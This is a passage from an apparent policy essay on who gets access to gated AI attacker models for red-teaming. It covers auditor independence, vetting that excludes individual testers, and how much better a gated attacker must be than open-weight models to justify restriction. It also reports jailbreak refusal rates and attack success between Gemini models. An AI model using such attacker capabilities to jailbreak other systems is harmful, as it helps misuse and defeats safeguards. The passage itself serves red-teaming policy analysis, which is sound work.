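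The first scale is still useful for addressing the complaint about developers choosing their own examiners. An auditor under the Illinois law could earn at most a 2, because the developer hires it. An auditor could earn a 3 if a regulator appointed it and paid for it with fees from each large developer. Developers object that a regulator might choose someone who can't protect their secrets. Illinois already requires auditors to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, and a regulator could impose the same condition on auditors it appoints.

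### Who gets left out

Vetting tends to favour people whom a provider can easily check. For example, a London security firm with a registered office and a legal department is easier to verify than a capable tester in Lagos who works alone and shares an internet connection. Daybreak's individual tier requires a paid plan and a physical key, and its strongest tier isn't open to individuals. Excluding capable testers is unfair to them, and it will also leave some failures unfound. Microsoft argues that many of the most serious ones can be found only with knowledge of a language or region that no internal team can fully supply.

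Providers can reply that somebody has to answer for how a dangerous tool is used, and that an organisation is easier to hold to account than a stranger. This seems right for the most powerful attacker models. But people can also show they are trustworthy in ways that don't depend on an employer. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites top performers to join paid or private testing work. A provider could accept a record of this kind, together with an identity check, from someone with no institution.

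Skill is becoming a barrier too. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The platform's community on the messaging service Discord, about 15,000 people by its own count, has not shrunk, but he said keeping it had taken a lot of work.

Poorer institutions could also share access. A regional university or public body could hold the approval, run the attacker model and supervise visiting testers from smaller groups. Daybreak's ban on passing access to third parties would probably rule this out, so providers would have to write an exception. Providers could also publish how many applications they accept and refuse from each country. This would take little work and would show whether the applicants they refuse have anything in common other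 than the risk they pose.

### When ordinary models can do the same job

Vetting may inconvenience honest testers with no benefit if a rejected criminal can use an ordinary reasoning model, which can already jailbreak many targets. The safeguards on the gated models also fail sometimes. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further safeguards around the model might have stopped some of the other 8.5%.

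The benefit of restricting access to an attacker model depends on how much better it is than the best one anyone can use. Google DeepMind's Gemini experiments, described earlier, allow a rough comparison. Gemini 4 Argon was the stronger attacker against both itself and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Flash never broke Argon within 150 tries. Restricting an attacker as strong as Argon would therefore have been worthwhile to protect either model, while restricting Flash would not have made Argon safer. It might have made Flash safer, but only if no other freely available model attacked Flash equally well.

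A provider can compare its attack generator with open-weight models before setting access terms, and again whenever a stronger open-weight model appears. If its generator no longer has an advantage, identity checks and waiting lists mainly burden defenders, and the provider should relax them. While a large advantage remains, restricting access can reduce misuse, though not stop it completely, because criminals who settle for a weaker generator will fail more often.
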